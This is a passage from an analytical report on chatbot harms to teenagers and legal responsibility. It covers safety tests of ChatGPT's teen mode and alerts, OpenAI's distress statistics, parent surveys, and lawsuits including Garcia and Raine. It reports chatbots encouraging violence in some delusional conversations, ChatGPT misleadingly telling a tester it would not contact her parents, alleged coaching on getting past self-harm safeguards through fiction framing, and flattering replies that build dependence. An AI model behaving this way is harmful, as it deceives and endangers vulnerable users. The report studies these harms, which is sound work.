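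Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, although xAI's Grok was an exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, close to 1. Because Anthropic's models had played the users and done the grading, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated Claude's test with an OpenAI model in both roles. Claude's average rose to 1.9, which was still better than any other chatbot's original score. All the simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, so real conversations would probably go wrong less often. But the test conversations lasted ten turns, much shorter than some that families have described.

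*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) also examines real transcripts, from people whose delusions grew during long conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases. When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged or assisted violence in 17% of cases. These percentages come from conversations that had already gone badly, so they are not estimates for ordinary users.

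Some of those conversations took place with older models, but *DelusionEval* (2026) found that newer chatbots still showed behaviour typical of delusional spirals. It tested them using transcripts from 18 people who reported such spirals. The finding weakens a company's possible defence that it has since fixed the problem.

### Parental alerts and age checks

The most detailed test of parental controls is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. Testers sent prompts to ChatGPT from teenage accounts that summer and repeated them after OpenAI launched the teen version, for a total of more than 4,000. Child psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor.

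| Share of replies to those 201 prompts that... | Before the teen version | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT generally refused to give the testers methods of self-harm, and reviewers judged much of its advice clinically sound. For many worried teenagers, a parent may be more useful than a hotline, so the change in the last row is an improvement. But the share of replies about suicide and self-harm that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Replies also became harder to read, and ChatGPT almost stopped asking questions such as whether the user was safe at that moment. The new settings may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have altered the underlying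 model during the same months.

To test the alerts, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers then wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. In the broader testing, which lasted for weeks, parents received four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious message and the other three days after. The two that came after the launch arrived within an hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation.

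ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the result, saying most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Alerts can begin only about three hours after the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some accounts earlier than that, but it did not publish how many.

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the seriousness of a message. But the accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for much longer, and either difference could explain the result, which considerably weakens the finding about new accounts. A better test would be to link an account, leave it unused for a week and then send one explicit message. The three-day delay is harder for OpenAI to explain, because that account had been in use for weeks.

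The waiting period is a problem because a parent who links the accounts immediately after discovering that a child is in danger may have no working alerts for three hours. OpenAI disclosed the delay on its help page only after the test. In one exchange, ChatGPT told a tester that it would not contact her parents, although alerts were on. A teenager who believed that and then saw a parent receive an alert would have good reason to feel deceived.

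Other apps show that faster alerts are possible. Common Sense Media found that with some mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent received a phone call within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which makes human review easier. They probably also receive fewer jokes and song lyrics that could be mistaken for signs of a crisis.

The age checks did badly too. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and, over seven days, sent about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Fowler, who works with the testing team, argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that a week is a long time for a child to go without the protections. OpenAI's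 program might have corrected the accounts later, since it also uses patterns that take time to appear. But OpenAI could at least ask for proof of age when a user says they are 13, since detecting that statement doesn't require a pattern.

A stricter program would mistakenly put more adults into the teen version, and they would have to prove their age to leave it. Most other apps in Brewster and colleagues' study did less to check age. Only nine of the 25 chatbots had any standard age check, even counting those that simply asked for a date of birth.

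Testers also easily bypassed the hours a parent had blocked. Break reminders appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, and never in three-hour sessions that testers had split across several chats. A parent who sees that blocked hours are turned on may reasonably believe the teenager is offline at midnight. That false belief can be worse than having no setting, because a parent who knew there was no limit might have taken the phone out of the bedroom.

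Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it tests. It also campaigns for stronger rules, and it used this report to call on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. It therefore has reasons to be lenient as well as reasons to be harsh. The published prompts and percentages are more useful than the overall rating of "Unacceptable Risk", which depends on how the group weighs each harm.

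### From a failed test to responsibility

CCDH found a serious fault in ChatGPT using only three invented teenagers and 60 prompts, so OpenAI could have found it too. Once the results were public in August 2025, OpenAI could no longer say that it had no warning. For an injury before that date, the test shows only what OpenAI might have learned by testing, not what it knew. In the invented case, the deployer could have discovered its missing alert in an afternoon by linking two test accounts and typing a few alarming messages. The parent could hardly have tested the model's replies, since Common Sense Media needed psychiatrists and thousands of prompts to judge them.

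Comparisons between products also provide some evidence of what developers can prevent. If one developer's model refuses to help plan an attack and another's agrees every time, the second developer could probably do better. This evidence is weaker if the safer model scores well by also refusing harmless requests, which most of these tests don't measure.

None of the results measures how often chatbots injure people. Testers deliberately write difficult prompts, so a model that fails on 44% of them might fail in only a tiny fraction of ordinary conversations. With enough users, that fraction could still involve many children.

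A missed alert also does not prove that an alert would have prevented an injury. Suppose five things must happen: the family links the accounts, the software detects the danger, a reviewer agrees, the parent sees the message in time, and the parent manages to help. If each has an 80% chance of happening, independently of the others, all five happen only about 33% of the time. Perfect software would raise that to 41%, and so would having every family link its accounts. In this example, a parent who never linked the accounts gave up a 41% chance of protecting the child.

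## Usage data and family surveys: what companies and parents can see

A company can send an alert only if it has noticed the danger, and parents can turn alerts on only if they know their child uses a chatbot. How much blame each deserves for not acting therefore depends partly on what they knew or could easily have found out. Companies' own data and surveys of families provide some evidence of this.

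### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so even a tiny share means many people.

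| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added together because some users show more than one sign. The figures are based on what people typed, not on diagnoses, so they leave out anyone who hides their despair and may include someone who is writing a dark story. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. If its software wrongly counted one user in 2,000, it would add 400,000 people to a row.

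Each estimate covers a single week. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million. The difference matters because a company has many chances to help someone who is in trouble for months and perhaps only one to help someone in a brief crisis.

OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT had improved at responding to conversations about suicide and self-harm. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, an updated GPT-5 model met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August 2025 version. OpenAI wrote the standard and graded the replies with its own software. Still, the company would find it hard to argue that the earlier failures were unavoidable, since it cut the failure rate from 23% to 9% in about two months.

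These estimates cover users of all ages and seem to be the latest of their kind. In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), they average less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2%, or fewer than 20,000 in every million, use it for more than three hours without stopping.

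An average can hide the small group of heavy users a parent would most want to know about. Milton, in *Around half of US teens are using AI chatbots*, describes a study of nearly 6,500 Americans aged 4 to 17 that used data from a parental monitoring app on their phones. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports that the children in the study who used AI apps spent an average of 2.37 minutes a day on them, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. Some used them for more than 40 minutes a day.

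A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), adds that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a break reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the reminders work, although many chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by showing reminders to a random half of the teenagers in long sessions and comparing the two groups.

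### Why accurate software raises many false alarms

A company can have experts check a random sample of conversations and estimate from it that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users may be in danger. Helping a particular person is harder because the company has to find that person among all 800 million.

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. The company also uses AI "judges" to review millions of conversations for bad behaviour by its models, and these can pick up a subtle change in a user's tone. Another tool writes short safety summaries that carry signs of danger from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's tests, these summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes.

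A classifier usually scores each conversation, and the company chooses how high the score must be to flag the user. Suppose that 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are in danger. A low threshold catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, while a high threshold catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%. A human reviewer needs three minutes for each flagged user and works 40 hours a week.

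| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Users in danger whom the software flags | 1,080,000 | 720,000 |
| Users in danger whom it misses | 120,000 | 480,000 |
| Other users whom it wrongly flags | 7,988,000 | 798,800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 47% |
| Full-time reviewers needed | About 11,300 | About 1,900 |

With the low threshold, the software wrongly flags only 1% of the people who are not in danger, but most of its flags are still wrong because those people vastly outnumber those who are. OpenAI makes the same point about a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms, but in this example it also leaves another 360,000 people without help.

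The number of reviewers a company has affects how many people in danger it misses. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. If a company sets a high threshold for human review because it has too few reviewers, it can't blame the technology for every case it misses.

The problem is worse for threats to other people, which are presumably much rarer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when the company detects a user planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. Suppose that 8,000 of the 800 million users are planning an attack. The software with the high threshold would flag 4,800 of them and about 800,000 other people, so only about one flag in 170 would be correct.

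### What OpenAI knew in 2025

In early 2025 OpenAI could have searched ChatGPT conversations for signs of distress. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

That March, OpenAI executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, and a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported troubling findings about heavy users. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an extract on the MIT Media Lab's website, safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company adopted the suggestion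 only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

The staff may have been right about the study. But a break reminder is easy to add and only slightly annoying, so even weak evidence was probably enough reason to try one. Withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people use would require much stronger evidence. By October 2025 OpenAI had its own estimates of how many users were in distress, so it could no longer claim to be unaware that there were many. Whether it knew about a particular user still depends on what its software flagged and who looked at the flag.

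OpenAI's figures are weak evidence of what the maker of a companion app knows, because people go to such apps for company and the share who are lonely or in distress is probably higher than on ChatGPT. The deployer in the invented case could have roughly estimated that share on its own app by having a clinician check 10,000 randomly chosen conversations with names removed. If 1% of all conversations showed signs of suicidal planning, the clinician would find about 100 in the sample.

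### What parents know

*What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, conducted in autumn 2025. Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots, while 51% of the parents said their teenager did, 18% said their teenager did not, and about three in ten were unsure. Even if every parent who said yes was right, at least 13 of every 64 teenagers who used chatbots, or one in five, had a parent who did not know about it.

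Just over half of the parents said they ever talk with their teenager about chatbots, and about four in ten said they never had. More than nine in ten had heard of chatbots, so most of the parents who had never talked about them knew they existed.

Parents probably know least about teenagers' use of chatbots for emotional support or advice, which is the use that matters most here. In the same survey, 12% of teenagers, or nearly one in five of those who use chatbots, said they had used one this way (Pew Research Center, 2026). Only 18% of parents would be comfortable with it, which gives teenagers a reason not to tell them. Pew also recruited the teenagers through their parents, so some may have been reluctant to admit it in the survey, and the true share could be higher.

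Fewer figures exist on companion chatbots. Gallagher (2025), in *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills*, reports Pew's findings that 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT and that Character.AI is more popular among teenagers from lower- and middle-income homes, 14% of whom use it. Pew ran its survey before Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors, so that share has probably fallen. In the monitoring-app study, seven of the 17 AI apps that at least ten of the children used were companion apps.

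Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* notes that 4% of teenagers told Pew they used chatbots "almost constantly", compared with 21% for TikTok. Among younger children, the monitoring app recorded chatbot use by 20.5% of those aged 10 to 12 and 9.4% of those aged 8 and 9. The app counted only phone use in families that had installed it, so it would have missed a child who used a chatbot on a school laptop.

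Parents who think of a chatbot as a homework tool are usually right. The Digital Wellness Lab surveyed nearly 3,000 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France, and its *Recommendations for Industry* reports that learning was the main use in all three countries. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. But a teenager who uses a chatbot for an essay can also write to it about wanting to die, and a parent who saw only the essay would have no reason to worry.

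Creative writing makes detection harder for companies as well, because software will mistake a few stories about violence or suicide for real plans. *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, another page from the lab, reports that 70% of Brazilian, 53% of American and 37% of French teenagers have used AI for creative writing.

In American households earning under $30,000 a year, 43% of parents had talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 56% in higher-income households. Three in ten lower-income parents were comfortable with a chatbot giving emotional support, perhaps because they cannot afford therapy. Relying on parental supervision would probably protect children in lower-income families less well than other children.

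Parents of adults can miss the danger too. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but they attributed this to her job search. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her parents, her therapist or her best friend, so they could not intervene.

### How many families use parental controls

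No chatbot company seems to have published how many families have turned on its parental controls. The best available evidence comes from Meta's virtual reality products. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a former Meta researcher said the company's own data showed that people using these products "overwhelmingly don't use parental supervision tools". The researcher gave no percentage there and is a critic of Meta, but had seen its internal research.

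Low adoption is weak evidence that parents don't care, because they may not know the controls exist, or may have tried them and found them useless. A company could reach more parents by asking for their contact details when a teenager signs up, instead of waiting for them to find the controls. But wider use would help only if the controls worked, and the alerts often failed in Common Sense Media's tests.

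### Meta's study of parental supervision

Meta has studied whether parental supervision is linked to healthier social media use. Its unpublished Project MYST, with the University of Chicago, followed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. The study became public through lawsuits, and the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study* reports what jurors in New Mexico heard about it in early 2026. The project also became a focus of a trial in Los Angeles against Meta and YouTube.

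In one study, one in three teenagers and one in ten parents reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms. The study found no link between how closely parents monitored their teenagers and how well the teenagers could regulate their attention to the platforms. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist and paid expert witness for New Mexico, told jurors that teenagers who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents trying to get them to stop.

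Lembke's account is good evidence against the idea that heavy users are simply unsupervised children, but much weaker evidence that supervision doesn't work. Suppose that without supervision, some teenagers would spend three hours a day on Instagram and others two. The parents of the first group step in and cut their use by an hour. Both groups now spend two hours a day, so a researcher who compares them finds no link between supervision and use, even though supervision worked. To test whether supervision works, Meta could have offered help with it to a random half of the families and compared the two groups of teenagers a few months later.

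Parents may also find chatbot use harder to monitor than social media use. They can often see that a teenager has been scrolling for hours, but a dangerous conversation with a chatbot may take ten minutes and look like homework from across the room.

### Whether chatbots cause the distress

OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million distressed users a week doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal. People in despair may go to a chatbot because it is private and available at any hour. A chatbot may also make some people worse and others better, and a count of distressed users can't separate the two groups. Project MYST illustrates the difficulty of establishing cause. Lembke testified that children experiencing trauma were more likely to report problematic use, and trauma could lead to both the distress and the heavy use.

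Researchers can partly solve this by following the same people over time. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* describes a Manchester study that did this for social media. It examined what happened when a child used social media more than usual for that child, rather than comparing heavy users with light users. This removes the effect of lasting differences between children, such as temperament or family income, but not the effect of other things that change at the same time. If a girl's parents separate, she may become unhappy and start talking to a chatbot every night without either change causing the other.

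Chatbot companies could get better evidence of whether a feature causes harm, because they decide who receives it and when. If a deployer gave a warmer persona to a random half of its adult users and signs of distress then rose only in that half, the persona would very probably be the cause. It would be wrong to run this test if the company already suspected the persona was dangerous. But companies often introduce changes gradually, and could compare users who have a new feature with users who don't have it yet.

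Companies could use their existing records to answer several questions about responsibility, including whether signs of distress increased after a particular model came out, how many of the users in OpenAI's estimates were minors, and how long a flagged conversation went unread. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several American states have subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of its users' safety, which might reveal some of these records. In the invented case, the family could learn from the deployer's log when the software first detected the teenager's distress and whether anyone at the company saw the warning before the injury.

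## Lawsuits and jury verdicts

A family that wants to see a chatbot company's records may have to sue for them. Lawsuits have revealed many facts that companies had not published, but a court file contains several kinds of statement. The family's complaint consists of allegations, and the company replies with its defences. Judges often rule on points of law long before anyone has tested the facts, and at that stage they assume the allegations are true. If the sides then settle, the company usually pays without admitting fault, and the court does not decide who was right.

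A Canadian tribunal decided one chatbot case on its facts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket first and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot had given. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. He ruled that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus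 interest and fees.

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and this one concerned a financial loss rather than an injury. Moffatt sued only the airline, so the tribunal never considered whether the chatbot's developer was responsible. But the tribunal rejected the excuse that Nissenbaum called blaming the computer, and the deployer in the invented case would probably fail with it too.

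### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Character Technologies ran Character.AI on a model it had trained itself, so it was both developer and deployer. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to go ahead.

Conway's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts as Garcia alleged them. Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over. His parents noticed that he was spending more time alone and had left the basketball team. They took him to a therapist, who did not know about the chatbot and thought social media was the problem. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. He found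 it five days later and exchanged messages with one of the app's characters moments before he died.

If these allegations are true, the parents noticed the distress, got professional help and used the crude control they had. They still did not learn what was in the conversations, and even the therapist looked for the cause in the wrong place.

Character Technologies argued that product liability law did not apply because its app was not a product. Conway ruled that it was a product, but only where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

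In the invented case, the missing alert and the sign-up page that accepted a false age are clearly matters of design. The model's encouraging reply is harder to classify. The family's lawyer would blame it on poor training, which is a design choice, while the company's lawyer would call it expression. Conway's ruling therefore makes it easier to sue over a deployer's missing safeguards than over the words a user read.

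According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), Judge Conway allowed claims including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices to proceed, but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights. But she wrote that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the model's output is speech, because the defendants had compared their chatbots to video game characters without explaining why words strung together by a language model should have the same protection. She did not rule that the output is *not* speech, and the company could have argued the point again later. FIRE's *Garcia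 v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by an American free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory and notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately. The settlement ended the case with the question unresolved.

Conway let the claims against Google continue on two theories, although Google did not run the app. The app's founders had worked at Google on an earlier language model, LaMDA. Garcia alleged that Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety policies, and later supplied the founders' new company with technology and computing power. After the decision, a Google spokesperson told ABC7 News that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it (*Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*).

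The first theory is that Google made a component of the product. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. Conway said Google would not be liable as a component maker merely because Character Technologies had used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and that the app could not have run without Google's specialised chips. On this theory, a developer that rents its model to a companion app has a weaker defence than Google did, because its model writes every reply.

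The second theory, aiding and abetting, is closer to blame because it requires actual knowledge of the wrong, not just carelessness about warning signs. Conway pointed to research by Google employees, who had warned that people might read too much meaning into a language model's text. She held that this could support an inference that Google knew the later app was defective. Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not, at this stage, consider any evidence of what Google did after 2021 to correct the problem. The objection has force, because a general worry about language models is not the same as knowing that a particular app was endangering teenagers. Garcia would have had to prove that knowledge at trial.

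There was no trial. In January 2026 the companies agreed "in principle" to settle several suits, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The television station KEYT reported that the agreement also included the founders and covered four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that its terms were not available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. In October 2026 the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so Garcia can't bring the same claims again.

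A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and make its internal emails public. The settlement is therefore not evidence that Google or Character Technologies was at fault. It also means that no jury decided how to divide fault between a companion app and the larger company that allegedly helped build it, which is the question most relevant to the invented case.

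### When the deployer goes bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

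Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on 404 Media's account of the chief executive's declaration, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company would have lost money even without the lawsuits, so its bankruptcy alone doesn't show that liability destroys AI companies.

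A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. An injured user becomes one of many creditors and is usually paid only after lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the bankruptcy. If $10 million were left for $100 million of ordinary claims, each creditor would receive 10% of its claim, so the family in the invented case would collect $10,000 of its $100,000. A teenager who has not yet connected an injury with the app might miss the deadline for filing a claim and get nothing.

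Victims can't simply sue the next owner either. The company says in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Rijo reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) that one bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, signed a contract in November that required a court order finding the buyer not liable for users' pre-sale interactions with the app.

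That bidder later won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court had scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, so neither was final in early December.

There is a good argument for protecting buyers from old claims. A buyer that inherited every claim would pay less for the app or not bid at all, leaving less money for creditors, including victims. But the app keeps running after the sale, and whatever made it dangerous may remain. The buyer is not to blame for injuries that happened before the sale, but it takes on the duties from then on because it now controls the personas, the age checks and the alerts.

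State attorneys general raised this risk two days after the filing. In a notice to the court, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they asked that any buyer check ages by more than a self-declared birth date, restrict minors' open-ended chats, keep safeguards for users in crisis and remove characters that claim to be doctors or therapists. They noted that the company's ban on open-ended chat for minors "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time". Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the contract template the company filed in November included none of the states' nine conditions. The company says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18 to the buyer, but this protects only users it has identified as minors, and the states think it has misclassified many children as adults.

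The bankruptcy's effect on the company's backers depends on what they did. Investors who only bought shares can lose what they paid, but they do not normally owe victims anything more. This ordinary rule of limited liability has a drawback here, because the venture capital firm a16z led a $150 million investment in 2023 in a company that had a risky product and, it turned out, could not support itself.

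Google's position was different because Garcia accused it of wrongdoing of its own. Her legal theories were therefore worth far more to a family than a claim against the app alone. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the company's model, about fifty times the two winning bids at the auction. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the founders and dozens of colleagues returned to Google as part of that deal.

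Garcia also alleged that the founders had set up Character Technologies to get around Google's safety rules, and that the 2024 deal left "a shell of a company". If she had proved this, it would have been the kind of evidence Cobbe and colleagues lack, showing that someone deliberately moved a risky product into a separate firm. Conway gave her time to look for evidence on whether the founders and the company were really one and the same, but the case settled before any ruling on that question, so future plaintiffs will have to start again. The deployer may run out of money, which gives them a practical reason to name the developer and any close partner in the first complaint.

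### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it that he wanted to die. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody stopped the conversations or told his family. They also alleged that when he wrote about leaving a sign of his plan for someone to find, ChatGPT urged him not to. They accused OpenAI of cutting short its safety tests to release the model, GPT-4o, before a competitor's product. Their claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

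OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. A defendant that leaves a defence out of its answer may lose the right to use it, so lawyers tend to include any that might work. The answer is therefore a poor guide to what anyone at OpenAI thinks about the death. Its arguments are still worth comparing with the conditions for blame, because other companies are likely to repeat them.

*Misuse.* OpenAI argued that Adam's improper use of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death. Its terms prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Morally, a company can hardly be blamed for a use that nobody could have expected, but OpenAI had written a rule against this use and built software to detect it. Adam's parents also alleged that ChatGPT had told him it could discuss self-harm for a story. If that is true, ChatGPT showed a distressed teenager how to bypass its safeguards.

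OpenAI pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. A breach of this term, like a breach of any other, leaves open whether OpenAI took reasonable care, for example in checking ages. Asking for consent probably would not have changed much either. Many parents would happily agree to a homework tool, and the Raines would not have seen any of the later conversations by signing a consent form.

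According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. This is a more serious defence because it concerns what the product did. It suggests that OpenAI had trained the model to respond to danger and that the model often did so. But it also suggests that the system repeatedly detected the danger, which makes it harder for OpenAI to plead ignorance. In CCDH's tests, ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then the harmful material, so counting the warnings is not enough. A jury would need to read the replies between them and ask why another warning should work when so many had failed. OpenAI said the family had quoted the conversations selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

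OpenAI also blamed other people for failing to respond to what it called obvious signs of distress. It noted that Adam had told ChatGPT that people he reached out to had ignored him. Of OpenAI's arguments, this one comes closest to making the parents a moral crumple zone. People around a suicidal teenager do sometimes miss signs they should have seen, but the clearest signs in this case were in the chat log, which was available to OpenAI's software and not to his parents. If a relative or teacher was also at fault, that might reduce the damages OpenAI owes, but not its blame.

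OpenAI's best argument is probably about causation. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. If so, his parents must show that the chatbot made a difference to someone who was already at high risk. Even if they can't show this, OpenAI could still have been careless.

### The California proceeding and the states' lawsuits

Other families have made similar claims. *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, an announcement by Tech Justice Law Project, a group that represents plaintiffs, reports that California's Judicial Council coordinated many of these suits, from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, in one San Francisco court as JCCP 5431. The suits all allege that GPT-4o was a defective product.

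Courts coordinate cases for efficiency, without deciding who is right. The main benefit to families is that one judge can deal with the arguments over OpenAI's internal documents once, instead of having them repeated in every courthouse. What a safety team knew before GPT-4o came out is the same in each case, but each family still has to show causation separately, through what the conversations did to one particular person.

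KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* gives an example from December 2026. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, was religious and liked painting. His father, Charbel, told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer, and that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. These are a grieving father's allegations and deserve a proper hearing. The count shows that the subject dominated the conversations, but a court would have to see who raised the idea first and how each reply developed it to learn whether it came from the boy or from ChatGPT.

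Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, and they emphasize what it told parents. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, safeguards that users can easily get around, and flattering replies that build dependence. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. A private class action filed on 13 October on behalf of a mother and her two children makes a similar claim about data.

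A state that sues over false advertising generally has to prove what the company said and that it was misleading. It does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. The state suits are therefore a better test of a company's honesty than of its responsibility for any injury. They also bear on parents' responsibility, because parents who relied on a false promise of safety are less to blame.

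Nine state courts may now consider much the same evidence and could disagree. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should count as one set of allegations rather than eight independent findings.

### Victims who never used the chatbot

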